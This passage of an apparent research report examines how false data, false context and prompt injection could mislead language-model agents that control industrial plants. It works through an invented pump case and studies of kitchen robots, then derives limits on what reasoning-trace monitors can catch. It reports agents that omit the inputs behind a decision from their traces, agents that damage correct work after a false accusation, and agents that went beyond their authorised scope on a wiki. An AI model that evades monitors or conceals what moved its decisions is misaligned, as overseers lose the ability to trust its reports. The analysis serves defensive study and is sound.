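Other studies cover different equipment. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) compares controllers on a physical greenhouse testbed, some working from a prompt alone and others with access to a database or a predictive model. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses 100 test cases for a modular production line, each pairing an event with the correct command. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) studies temperature control in a single zone and leaves tests on real hardware, with ordinary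 sensor noise, to future work.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes the most detailed test, on a simulated chemical plant with a reactor that makes acetone, a column that purifies it, eight local controllers, 22 alarms and a spare for each of five pumps. When something goes wrong, the agent receives the current readings, a ranked list of likely faults, and facts about the equipment from a database. It returns up to three commands and a justification. It can change a setpoint within a fixed range, change the feed rate, start a spare pump, operate auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. It cannot change the trip limits or override the simulated safety system.

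Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. In one set of runs, GPT-5 nano reduced this to nine, or to five when software checked each plan before execution. With the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, the plant stopped 13 times when the model worked alone and 15 times when a second call to the same model reviewed its plans.

These results are promising for ordinary faults, but each combination of model, check and scenario ran only once. The simulation also paused while the model worked, so the time it took could not affect the outcome.

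### Instructions, false data and false context

An attacker can mislead a language model agent in three ways. To compare them, suppose a pump has a failing bearing and the attacker wants the pump to keep running.

| Route | What the attacker supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A command hidden in material the agent reads | A work order tells the agent to keep the pump running |
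| False data | An untrue measurement or record | The vibration reading stays at a healthy level |
| False context | An untrue account of what the readings mean or which limits apply | A maintenance note describes the vibration sensor as faulty |

*Prompt injection* exploits a language model's weak separation between instructions and information. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) divides its effects into two kinds. The injected text may make the agent use a tool it would not otherwise have used, or corrupt the values the agent passes to the right tool.

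An attacker can influence an agent's decisions with false data, even if the agent never mistakes data for an instruction, because the agent has to read data to make decisions. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this "judgment manipulation". A false reading can mislead a language model just as it can mislead a solver.

False context is a much bigger problem for language models than for solvers. A solver takes its limits from fixed fields, so an attacker needs access to those fields to change a limit. A language model may accept a new limit from any document that appears to have authority. It may also accept a written reason to disregard a reading, which most solvers cannot take as input.

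The routes can overlap. A note that falsely describes a sensor as faulty and includes an instruction to ignore its alarms combines false context with an injected command.

### A pump that runs to failure

In an invented case, an agent manages a cooling-water pump and has instructions to avoid stoppages. The pump normally vibrates at 2 mm/s, and an alarm sounds at 7 mm/s. Someone with an account on the maintenance system files a false note saying that the vibration sensor has read too high since its last service and that a replacement is on order. The note looks like any other maintenance note and contains no command.

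A week later a bearing starts to wear. Vibration rises to 9 mm/s and the alarm sounds. The reading is accurate because nobody has tampered with the sensor. Before acting, the agent looks up the pump's history, as a careful operator would, and finds the note. Language models are good at this kind of search, which also helps the agent find a false note like this one. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that finds earlier pump failures in five years of logs, even though technicians described them in different words.

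The agent now has to decide whether to stop the pump. Suppose replacing the bearing immediately means a four-hour stoppage, while a failure during operation means 40 hours. If $p$ is the probability that the bearing is failing, keeping the pump running causes an average of $40p$ hours of downtime, so the agent should stop it whenever $p$ is above 0.1.

Suppose also that an alarm from a working sensor means a failing bearing 80% of the time. An alarm from a faulty sensor means nothing, which leaves the usual 1% chance of a bad bearing. If the agent gives the note a probability $q$ of being true, then

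$$p = 0.01q + 0.8(1-q).$$

Without the note, $q$ is zero and $p$ is 0.8. Keeping the pump running would lose an average of 32 hours, so the agent stops it. If the agent finds the note and treats it as 95% likely to be true, $p$ falls to about 0.05 and the expected loss falls to two hours, so the agent keeps the pump running. The real chance of a failing bearing is still 80%, and the expected loss is still 32 hours.

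A language model would seldom write out this calculation, but any decision to discount an alarm involves the same trade-off. The agent keeps the pump running only if $q$ is above about 0.89, so the attack works only if the agent trusts the note that much. If it treated the note as 80% likely to be true, it would expect to lose nearly seven hours by keeping the pump running, and would stop it.

Over the next day the vibration reading climbs to 12 mm/s. A worsening bearing would cause this, but so might a worsening sensor, and the agent may treat the rise as further evidence that the note is right. Then the bearing seizes and the pump is out of service for 40 hours. An investigator would find that the agent had read the alarm, checked the history and given a sensible reason for its decision. Even a completely accurate reasoning trace would show that the agent was trying to avoid a stoppage.

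A false operating limit could produce the same result. If a planted document raised the alarm limit from 7 to 11 mm/s after an overhaul, the agent could accept the sensor as accurate and still treat 9 mm/s as normal.

The agent could have found out the truth without relying on the note, by comparing the vibration with the bearing's temperature or the motor's current, or by asking a technician to hold a portable meter against the pump.

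### Why instruction filters miss false data and false context

Most defences against prompt injection try to stop the agent from following commands in the material it reads. Some developers train the model to obey only the user's request, but this would not protect the pump because the agent never disobeys that request. Others use a second program to scan incoming text for commands, but the note about the sensor contains none.

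MELON, a more elaborate defence, runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden. Wen and colleagues explain that if the agent still makes similar tool calls, the retrieved text is probably steering it. An agent given only a note about a faulty sensor, with no request, would probably do nothing in particular, so MELON would have little to flag.

Wen and colleagues' defence keeps retrieved documents away from the main agent. A separate worker reads each document and returns only values that fit a fixed format. This reduced the success rate of injection attacks to 0.78% on AgentDojo, a standard set of tests. But false values can also fit the format, so the defence would still pass a false vibration reading of 2 mm/s or a false sensor status of "faulty" to the main agent.

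These defences work as their designers intended, and some designers state what they don't cover. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, assumes that nobody has tampered with retrieved content on its way to the agent. A filter can recognise a command from its wording, but the wording of a maintenance note does not show whether a sensor is faulty, so someone would have to check the sensor.

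### Kitchen robots that read false notices

Most attack experiments on language models concern office software or robots. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested household robots in a simulated kitchen, where a language model, GPT-4o-mini, planned their actions. The experiment comes close to testing false context because some of its planted texts gave false reasons. In the main test, a robot had to put bread, lettuce and tomato in the fridge within 30 steps. Without an attack, it succeeded in seven of ten runs.

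The attacker wanted the robot to break a mug and an egg. Nagaraja and colleagues added text either to the robot's task or to its list of observations, as if the robot had read a notice in the kitchen. They tried five wordings in each location and ran each one five times. The table gives the results for text placed among the observations.

| Added text | Attacker's actions completed | Runs in which the robot finished its own task |
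|---|---|---|
| A plain command to break the objects | 20% | 4 of 5 |
| The command presented as a system override | 50% | 0 of 5 |
| The command with a false reason, that the objects are contaminated | 70% | 2 of 5 |
| The command in a format that resembles the robot's own actions | 70% | 2 of 5 |
| A false report that the fridge is leaking coolant, with a command to use the bin | 20% | 0 of 5 |

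The plain command and the contamination notice told the robot to do the same thing, but it broke two of ten objects after the command and seven of ten after the notice. This comparison is the experiment's closest measure of what false context adds, but the notice also sounded more official and urgent, and five runs per wording is very few. The experiment did not test a false reason without a command.

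The coolant report had a different effect. In all ten runs across both locations, the robot put no food in the fridge, and in nine of them it also failed to carry out the attacker's alternative. Nagaraja and colleagues conclude that the robot treated the fridge as broken but could not act on the new instruction. In a plant, a false report that a working machine is unusable might cause a stoppage in the same way, even if the agent ignored any accompanying commands.

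The attacks worked less well when the goal required several steps. With three of the wordings, Nagaraja and colleagues also tried to make the robot put a knife in the microwave, which takes four actions in the right order. The robot completed an average of 15% of those actions when the text was among its observations, compared with 63% for breaking the mug and egg. This is only a little reassuring for a plant, because the attack on the pump only requires the agent to leave the pump running.

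In 10 of the 80 single-robot runs, the robot finished both its own task and the attacker's. Anyone who checked only whether the food had reached the fridge would have missed those attacks.

Nagaraja and colleagues also tested teams of robots controlled through one shared call to the model. When they planted the contamination notice in the first robot's observations, the second robot carried out some of the attacker's actions in all five runs, but the first robot never did so when the notice was in the second robot's observations. They attribute this difference to the model choosing the first robot's action before it reached the notice, which seems doubtful because a model normally processes the whole prompt before producing any output. Whatever the cause, the result suggests that when one model controls several machines, a false note about one could affect decisions about the others. Giving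 each robot its own call to the model reduced the spread but did not eliminate it.

The success rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve, because Nagaraja and colleagues inserted the text directly instead of having a camera read it, and the robots had no protection against injection. GPT-4o-mini is also a small, older model.

### Agents given false results by their tools

Agents that use software tools often accept what the tools return. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) calls the difference between the assumed and actual reliability of tools a "trust gap". An attacker who controls the tools can give the agent a false picture of its environment. An agent that controls a plant and gets all its readings through one software tool would be vulnerable in the same way.

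*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tests fourteen models with corrupted results from a web search, another language model and a program that runs code. The false results need not contain any command. No model consistently resisted them across all three tools. In some cases the agent questioned the result and mentioned the correct value, but still gave the false one as its answer without a warning. A plant agent that behaved like this might write that a pressure reading looked wrong and then use it to choose a setpoint.

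False accusations are an even closer parallel to the maintenance note. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), agents damaged correct, finished work in up to 60% of runs after being wrongly told that it contained a mistake. Weaker models tended to accept the accusation and act on it, while stronger models often found evidence that the work was correct and then damaged it anyway. In both this study and the pump example, the agent receives a false statement that it could check, although a person's accusation puts more direct pressure on the agent than a note in a database does.

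*Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (2026) studies a team of language-model robots in which one member may deliberately report false sensor measurements to the others.

### How far these results apply to a plant

Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment in which they gave deliberately falsified inputs to a language-model agent running an industrial process. There is also little work on the documents such an agent would read. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which examines attacks on industrial documents, reports that no earlier literature directly discusses how targeted injection might affect them.

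The closest evidence from process control comes from an accidental fault in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated chemical plant. In some scenarios, the reactor's pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low. The local controller closes a vent to bring the reading back to its target of 3.0 bar, which would push the true pressure towards 4.2 bar. An interlock acts at 4.0 bar, and it works because it receives the true pressure from the simulator. When the fault was left in place with no agent, the plant stopped about three hours later.

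In a separate test, statistical monitoring detected this fault within a minute, because the pressure reading suddenly stopped matching the others. The agent therefore had a warning that a careful attacker would try to avoid giving. The inputs that Vyas and Mercangöz list for the agent also include no maintenance notes or messages from staff, so the experiment does not appear to test the effect of false context.

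The results from robots and office tools probably apply to a plant in one important respect, because all these systems put outside text into the same prompt as the agent's instructions. Nagaraja and colleagues argue that this exposes any agent that reads data from its surroundings to hijacking. The effect may last longer in a plant. In office-type tasks with four steps, Wen and colleagues found that injected commands succeeded 61% of the time when they arrived in the first step but only 6% in the third. The agent processes early text again at every later decision. A false maintenance note could stay on file for months, and the agent might retrieve it whenever the pump triggered an alarm.

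The success rates are unlikely to carry over. Nothing prevented the kitchen robot from breaking a mug, whereas the chemical plant's agent could issue only a few kinds of command. This limits what an injected instruction can achieve, but it gives little protection against the false note about the pump, because an agent restricted in this way can still do nothing. A plant agent also has more evidence, since it can often compare several measurements of the same machine, while the kitchen robot had no way to test an egg for contamination.

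A language model agent in a plant has more options than the agents in some tests. *Trust No Tool* (2026) tests agents that receive untrustworthy feedback from their tools, but they can only execute or reject an action. A plant agent could slow a pump or send someone to inspect it, so a score for accepting or rejecting false feedback may not predict what it would do.

Harm is also harder to recognise in a plant. When an office agent sends money to a stranger, the action looks wrong, but whether a plant command is safe often depends on the conditions at the time. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command to move forward, which is safe in an open space and catastrophic near a cliff. Keeping a pump running is likewise almost always right, but can occasionally cause harm. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026)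 makes a similar point about plans, which can read as reasonable and still be unsafe because of the forces and timing involved.

### Does broad knowledge protect the agent?

A language model has an advantage over a solver or a trained policy because it has learned from a huge amount of text about machines. It may connect a worn bearing with heat and a higher motor current even if nobody programmed that connection. It can also ask someone to check a thermometer that may be giving a false temperature, which a solver can do only if an engineer has given it that option.

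Some evidence suggests that this knowledge helps with diagnosis. In the simulated chemical plant, a fixed set of rules ranked a true fault first in 14 of the 20 scenarios, compared with 15 for GPT-5 nano and 18 for the larger GPT-5 mini. However, most of the mistakes involved faults with similar early symptoms, such as a restricted vent and a false pressure reading. An agent under attack needs to make this same distinction between a problem in the plant and a problem in the data.

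General knowledge is also too imprecise to catch a slightly false reading. A model would surely detect a reading of 200 °C in a machine hall, but so would a simple range check. The thermometer in the earlier example was wrong by 3 °C, which is about as large as one model's error in predicting a heater's temperature only 30 seconds ahead. A model that imprecise would have no basis for flagging the false reading. Newer models may well predict better, and an agent could use a proper simulator for the calculation, but then the protection would come from the simulator.

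Noticing a problem also helps only if the agent acts on it. The models that mentioned the correct value but reported the false one had the knowledge they needed, and so did the stronger models that damaged work they had just found to be correct. More knowledge might therefore improve an agent's comments on a false reading more than its decisions.

An agent that reads unrestricted text can be attacked through that text, and its extra knowledge currently seems insufficient to offset the danger. This judgement rests on indirect evidence, and a test of the strongest models on a realistic plant could change it. The balance is different for an agent that receives only readings, alarms and engineering data, as in the simulated chemical plant. It can use much of its knowledge without being exposed to false notes, but it would also miss genuine ones, such as a correct report that a vibration sensor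 is faulty.

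## Has this happened in a real plant?

No attacker appears to have used false inputs to steer an AI optimiser in an industrial plant, judging by news coverage. Three news searches on 4 December 2026 found no confirmed case, but they did not cover incident databases, official registers or the wider web, so they could have missed a documented one.

However, false readings have misled the people and the simpler controllers that run plants. The two most useful examples are the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery, which involved no attacker, and Stuxnet, malicious software written to damage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz.

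### The Texas City refinery explosion

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) gives the official account.

Workers were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower that separated light hydrocarbons from heavy ones. Its level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. During the night, an operator filled the tower until the gauge read 99%. The written procedure called for 50%, but overfilling was common practice because the level usually dropped during a startup. One high-level alarm sounded. A second, independent alarm did not sound because its worn parts had jammed, and nobody noticed. The liquid was already 13 feet deep, four feet above the highest point the gauge could measure.

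The day shift resumed filling at 9:51 a.m. The control room operator kept the outlet valve closed because he understood that the heavy product should not go to storage. Liquid flowed in at 20,000 barrels a day, or more than 800 an hour, and for about three hours almost none flowed out.

| Time | Level shown in the control room | True level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
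| 12:42 p.m. | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The instrument's reading fell while the tower filled. According to the Board, out-of-date records probably led technicians to calibrate the instrument for the wrong liquid density.

The operator expected the level to drop as the tower heated up, so the false reading looked right to him, and the second alarm's silence seemed to confirm it. He also believed the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed within the instrument's range. The agent in the overheated machine hall made the same mistake.

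At 12:41 p.m. the pressure rose because the rising liquid was compressing the gas above it. The crew had seen high pressure in earlier startups and attributed it to overheating. They vented some gas and turned down the furnace, and the operator began to open the outlet. This should have helped, but the hot liquid leaving the tower heated the liquid coming in. The contents of the tower expanded, and at 1:14 p.m. they overflowed. Relief valves opened, and flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling truck probably ignited. The people who died were contractors working in or near temporary trailers close to the stack.

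The false reading was only one cause. The Board blames organisational failures at every level of BP, including years of cost-cutting. The operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. A glass gauge that would have shown the level directly had been too dirty to read for several years. The control system displayed flow into and out of the tower on separate screens. The outflow meter was also wrong. It showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving the tower when probably nothing was. Even so, anyone who compared that reading with the inflow would have seen that the tower was filling.

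Texas City is therefore good evidence that false readings can make a dangerous action look normal without any attacker. It is weaker evidence about how an optimising agent would have behaved. An agent would not have been tired, and it might have compared the two flows at every step if its engineers had built in that comparison. But three separate faults (the level reading, the silent alarm and the outflow meter) happened to hide the same problem, and a competent attacker would try to arrange this deliberately.

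### Stuxnet

Researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) explains that Stuxnet contained two quite different attacks on the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

The earlier attack tried to damage the centrifuges by raising the gas pressure inside them. The malware placed itself between the plant's instruments and the program that protected the centrifuges. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure build. Operators and alarm software would have received normal readings. Symantec, a security company that also analysed this version, found that the malware stopped operators from changing valve settings during an attack.

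The plant's own program kept running on the replayed readings, but its commands no longer had an effect, and the attackers' code operated the valves instead. In goal hijacking, by contrast, the deceived controller itself gives the harmful command.

One part of the earlier attack comes closer to this. Small separate controllers measured the pressure in each group of centrifuges and opened an exhaust valve if it rose too high. Langner thinks, though he is not certain, that the attackers altered the calibration so that the controllers would read normal pressure however high it really was, rather than ordering the valves to stay closed. If he is right, the controllers kept their original goal and logic, and left the valves closed because the pressure readings were normal. They were not optimisers, since each one only compared a reading with a threshold. But the same false reading would not have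 led an optimiser that relied on it to open the valves either.

Stuxnet's later attack changed the centrifuges' speed and did not replay recorded readings. It suspended the plant's normal program, so any connected screen would have kept showing the last values from before the attack. Langner says almost every publication on Stuxnet wrongly attributes the replay to this simpler attack.

It is unclear how much damage either attack did. The Institute for Science and International Security found that at least 11 groups of centrifuges in one section of the plant suffered a major problem between November 2009 and late January 2010. The timing fits the later attack better, since the attackers changed tactics in 2009. But Langner points out that nobody knows how many controllers the malware infected, and that the plant's problems that year could have had another cause. These centrifuges also broke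 often without interference, and officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency put the normal failure rate at up to 10% a year.

The attackers may have relied on this. Langner argues that the pressure attack could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but that its designers carefully avoided this because Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. He thinks they wanted the machines to wear out early. An attacker who hijacked an optimiser could similarly aim for extra wear and let the owner blame the equipment.

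### False results from engineering software

A more recently discovered case involves a false model instead of false readings. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes fast16, malware whose main components date from 2005. It corrupts engineering simulations without touching any machinery. It alters only certain calculations related to nuclear weapons, so that engineers get wrong results with no sign of a fault.

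An optimising agent with a corrupted model would be in much the same position as those engineers. But fast16 affected design work, where the engineers had time to repeat a calculation or test a part. An agent that adjusts a plant every five minutes has less chance to find the error before acting on it, although later measurements may correct the model, as they did in the machine hall.

### The attacks and agent incidents of 2026

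Attackers caused physical damage at several sites in 2026, but the public accounts do not describe anyone deceiving an optimiser. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder took manual control of refrigeration valves and left them open, which destroyed the compressors. Other attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), nobody has publicly attributed any of the water or gas-turbine attacks to AI.

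The food producer's case supports the objection that an attacker with enough access can attack the plant directly. Such attacks are rare, perhaps because they require so much expertise. The case comes from the security company Kaspersky's review of roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, only a handful of which reached the machinery. Help Net Security concludes from the review that sending a command to a controller is easy, but knowing which command will break the machine takes years of experience in an industry.

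An optimiser could make that knowledge less important, because it works out the harmful setting itself. The attacker in the machine hall needed to know very little about the cooling, but the attackers in the power-grid experiments still needed detailed knowledge.

In one 2026 case, an unidentified intruder used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models in a campaign against Mexican government organisations, including a water utility that serves the Monterrey area. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Claude identified a system connected to the utility's operations as a potentially critical target. Dragos, the security company that investigated, found no evidence that the intruder got into the operational systems. The target was the utility's own controls, which no AI was running.

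Agents acting outside their authorised scope are a separate problem. In September 2026, researchers announced they had found 18,000 posts from AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) reports that thousands of agents had turned an obscure German wiki into a makeshift way to communicate. The agents were not controlling a plant, and nobody had falsified plant data to make them do this.

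The wiki incident is evidence about how far agents can reach and how well their developers supervise them. A company that read about it might restrict its plant agent to a short list of permitted actions. This would be sensible, but it would not have prevented the attack on the machine hall, where the agent took only permitted actions. Unlike an agent that exceeds its authority, a hijacked optimiser may never take an action that its owner can recognise as unauthorised.

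### What the absence of reports can show

If hijacked optimisers were regularly destroying equipment, some cases would probably have become public. The absence of reports is therefore evidence against frequent, spectacular attacks. It is much weaker evidence against rare or quiet ones, partly because attackers have had few opportunities.

A rough calculation shows how few. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* cites a count of 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, by the security company Waterfall. Survey figures from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, suggest that about 10% of industrial organisations at most have an AI system that they know can write to their controls. If attackers chose their victims without regard to AI, about six of the 57 attacks would have hit such organisations. Suppose that attackers worked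 through the AI in one case out of ten. The expected number of hijackings in a year would then be about 0.6, and the chance of seeing none would be

$$e^{-0.6} \approx 0.55.$$

So even if every case became public, a year without one would be slightly more likely than not. If investigators recognised only one case in five, the chance of such a year would rise to about 89%. The one in ten and the one in five are invented figures, and the organisations that answer surveys may differ from those that attackers choose. But under any similar assumptions, a year or two without a public case is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

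Recognising a case would also be difficult. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* reports on a survey of nearly 700 professionals. In it, 34% said their organisation had suffered an incident in the past year, but only 13% claimed full visibility across their office and industrial systems. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) notes that 72% of the incidents in the same survey caused downtime. Downtime is hard to miss, but an attack that only wasted fuel or shortened a machine's life might never be counted.

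Some owners might not think to investigate the AI. In a separate SANS survey, 26% of operational AI deployments could write data or commands to control systems, and respondents were unsure about another 26%. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) explains that these systems typically combine products from an AI company, a cloud host and an automation vendor, and that none of them documents whether the combined system can send commands.

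Investigators who suspected the AI would still have to prove that its inputs were false. At Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board worked out the true liquid level in the tower by calculating how much had entered and left. It also tested the instruments, conducted 370 interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. Few companies would put that much effort into investigating a compressor that failed two years early. They would more likely attribute the failure to a worn part, a faulty sensor or a mistake by the agent.

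Even a case that leaves evidence can take years to discover. Someone submitted a sample of the early Stuxnet attack to a public virus-checking service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was at the time. Langner doubts that anyone would have discovered it without the later version, which was much easier to spot. The core of fast16 was about twenty years old when researchers described it, and most AI agents that control equipment are far newer than that.

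## Why does the agent's own reasoning not reveal the manipulation?

A language-model agent usually produces a *reasoning trace*, the text in which it works out or explains its decision. Reading the trace seldom reveals that someone has deceived the agent, because the agent reasons correctly from the false data. Suppose a language model had controlled the overheated machine hall. It might have written that the hall was at 24 °C with 80 kW of cooling, that the machines must therefore be producing less heat than before, and that 50 kW would now keep the hall at 27 °C. As the original example showed, a real fall in the machines' heat output would have produced the same readings, so the agent would have written the same text.

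A *monitor* is a person or program that reads traces for signs of trouble. A monitor that has only the trace can check the agent's logic and arithmetic, but these are sound whether or not the agent has been manipulated.

### The most a monitor could catch

Language models vary their wording, and false data may leave faint signs in a trace, so the two cases are rarely identical. The *total variation distance* measures how far apart they are. Let $P(t)$ be the probability that the agent writes trace $t$ when its data are true, and $Q(t)$ the probability that it writes $t$ under attack. Then

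$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t |Q(t)-P(t)| = \max_A\,|Q(A)-P(A)|,$$

where $A$ is any set of traces. The distance is 0 if the agent writes every trace equally often in both cases, and 1 if no trace ever occurs in both.

A detector is a rule that flags some set $A$ of traces. Its catch rate is $Q(A)$ and its false-alarm rate is $P(A)$, so the definition gives

$$\text{catch rate} \le \text{false-alarm rate} + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

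If the distance is 0.1 and the operator tolerates false alarms on 1% of honest traces, no detector can catch more than 11% of attacks. This limit applies whether the detector is a human expert, a keyword search or another language model. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) uses the same limit for detectors that examine sensor data.

The table gives an invented example with three kinds of trace.

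| Content of the trace | Share when the data are true | Share under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Routine reasoning | 90% | 80% |
| A remark that a reading looks odd | 9% | 15% |
| A request to check a sensor | 1% | 5% |

The shares differ by 10, 6 and 4 percentage points, and half of their sum is 10 points, so the distance is 0.1. A monitor that flags both remarks and requests catches 20% of attacks and raises false alarms on 10% of honest traces. This 10-point gap is the largest possible. A monitor that flags only requests raises false alarms on 1% of honest traces and catches 5% of attacks, less than half of the 11% maximum at that false-alarm rate.

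Even an 11% detection rate would be of little use if attacks are rare. An agent that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate means about three false alarms daily. If one decision in 10,000 were based on false data, only about one alarm in 900 would be genuine.

A long attack gives the monitor more chances to detect it. If ten traces were independent and each had a distance of 0.1, their combined distance could be as much as $1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65$. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because the agent tends to make the same remark about a persistent false reading, or no remark, every time. If independent traces each have a distance of zero, their combined distance is also zero, however many the monitor reads.

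The distance also depends on which honest days the monitor uses for comparison. In the hall, it is zero compared with days on which the machines really produce less heat. But if such days make up only one honest day in a hundred, a monitor that flagged all of them would catch this attack every time, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It would only have detected an unusual day, though, and someone would still have to check the thermometer to learn whether the reading was false. An attacker can also avoid unusual values, as Stuxnet's designers did by replaying readings from normal operation.

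### Why writing out the reasoning adds no evidence

An agent that knows a lot about machines might seem able to put evidence of tampering into its trace that its data do not contain. It can't, if it computes the trace only from those data and its fixed knowledge. Write the trace as $t=f(x,k,r)$, where $x$ is everything the agent receives, $k$ is its fixed knowledge and $r$ is the randomness in how it generates text. The attack changes only $x$. In that case

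$$\mathrm{TV}(P_t,Q_t)\le \mathrm{TV}(P_x,Q_x),$$

so the traces are at most as far apart as the inputs. This is a form of the *data processing inequality*.

No detector for the agent's traces can beat every possible detector for its inputs. Anyone with a trace detector could give the inputs to a copy of the agent, let it write a trace, and apply the detector to the result. That procedure is itself a detector for inputs, and it performs as well as the trace detector.

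The inequality limits the best possible detector, which few plants have. An operator may overlook a small mismatch between a pump's vibration and its motor current, but an agent might describe it in a sentence anyone could understand. The trace then makes existing evidence easier to use. If the agent asks a technician to take a measurement, the result is a new input, so the original data alone no longer sets the limit. The same is true when a monitor has its own source of information about the plant.

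### A faithful trace built on false data

Researchers call a trace *faithful* if it reflects the factors that shaped the model's answer. The machine hall would still overheat even if the agent's trace were perfectly faithful.

A related property is *monitorability*, which *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as how reliably a monitor can infer something of interest about a model's behaviour from its trace. Much of the interest in monitorability comes from models that misbehave. The paper cites experiments by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which monitors detected cheating on programming tasks better when they could read the model's trace than when they saw only its actions and outputs.

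That success doesn't carry over to a deceived agent. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), a monitor works only if a model that carries out a misaligned action requiring reasoning puts the corresponding "incriminating reasoning" into its trace. An agent that cheats on a test has such reasoning to write down, but the agent in the hall is trying to do what its operator asked, so a faithful account of its reasoning contains nothing incriminating.

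### An unfaithful trace that hides what moved the decision

A trace can also leave out the input that changed the decision. Suppose the agent controlling the failing pump reads the false note about the vibration sensor and keeps the pump running because of it, but writes only that short periods of high vibration are common. A monitor would then have no reason to look for the note.

To test whether a model's reasoning trace leaves out something that influenced its answer, researchers usually plant a hint in a question. They ask the question with and without the hint, keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and count how often the trace mentions it. Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.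 The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length does not indicate that an explanation is complete.

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models answered 498 questions on academic subjects in 41,832 runs, and hints changed the answer in 10,276 of those runs.

| Measure | Share of influenced answers that acknowledged the hint |
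|---|---|
| Least faithful model, Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% |
| Most faithful model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% |
| Consistency hints, all models | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy hints, all models | 53.9% |

Sycophancy hints, which play on a model's tendency to agree with the user, are probably the closest of these to a false maintenance note, since both present someone else's opinion as a reason. Young also counted keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. Some of the gap may arise because final answers are shorter. Either way, an operator who sees only the agent's closing justification would miss much of what the full trace contains.

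These percentages are less exact than they look. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint in its reasoning can depend heavily on the kind of hint. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If plant agents behaved similarly, they would be least likely to acknowledge an attacker's note when it looked like ordinary useful information, which is how a competent attacker would write it.

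Larger models do not reliably produce more faithful reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered models' reasoning traces, for example by inserting mistakes, to see whether the answers changed. Models relied heavily on the trace in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others, and larger models were less faithful on most of the tasks. In Young's later comparison, a model's family and training predicted faithfulness better than its size did.

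*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions, without artificially planted hints. One common sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length were unfaithful less often, but still sometimes were.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that reasoning traces tend to be more faithful when the model needs the reasoning to get the answer right. The same work also found "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. A plant agent that calculates a new setpoint step by step would therefore probably reveal which readings it used, but its stated reasons for leaving a pump running deserve less trust because that decision requires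 no calculation. Models can also learn to keep their traces free of whatever a monitor looks for.

### Measuring what monitors catch, and training models to help them

A monitor can appear better at spotting an influence than it is. Suppose researchers run the pump agent 100 times with the false note and 100 times without it. The agent keeps the pump running 60 times with the note and 20 times without. The monitor reads the traces from the 60 runs and reports that the note influenced the agent in 30 of them.

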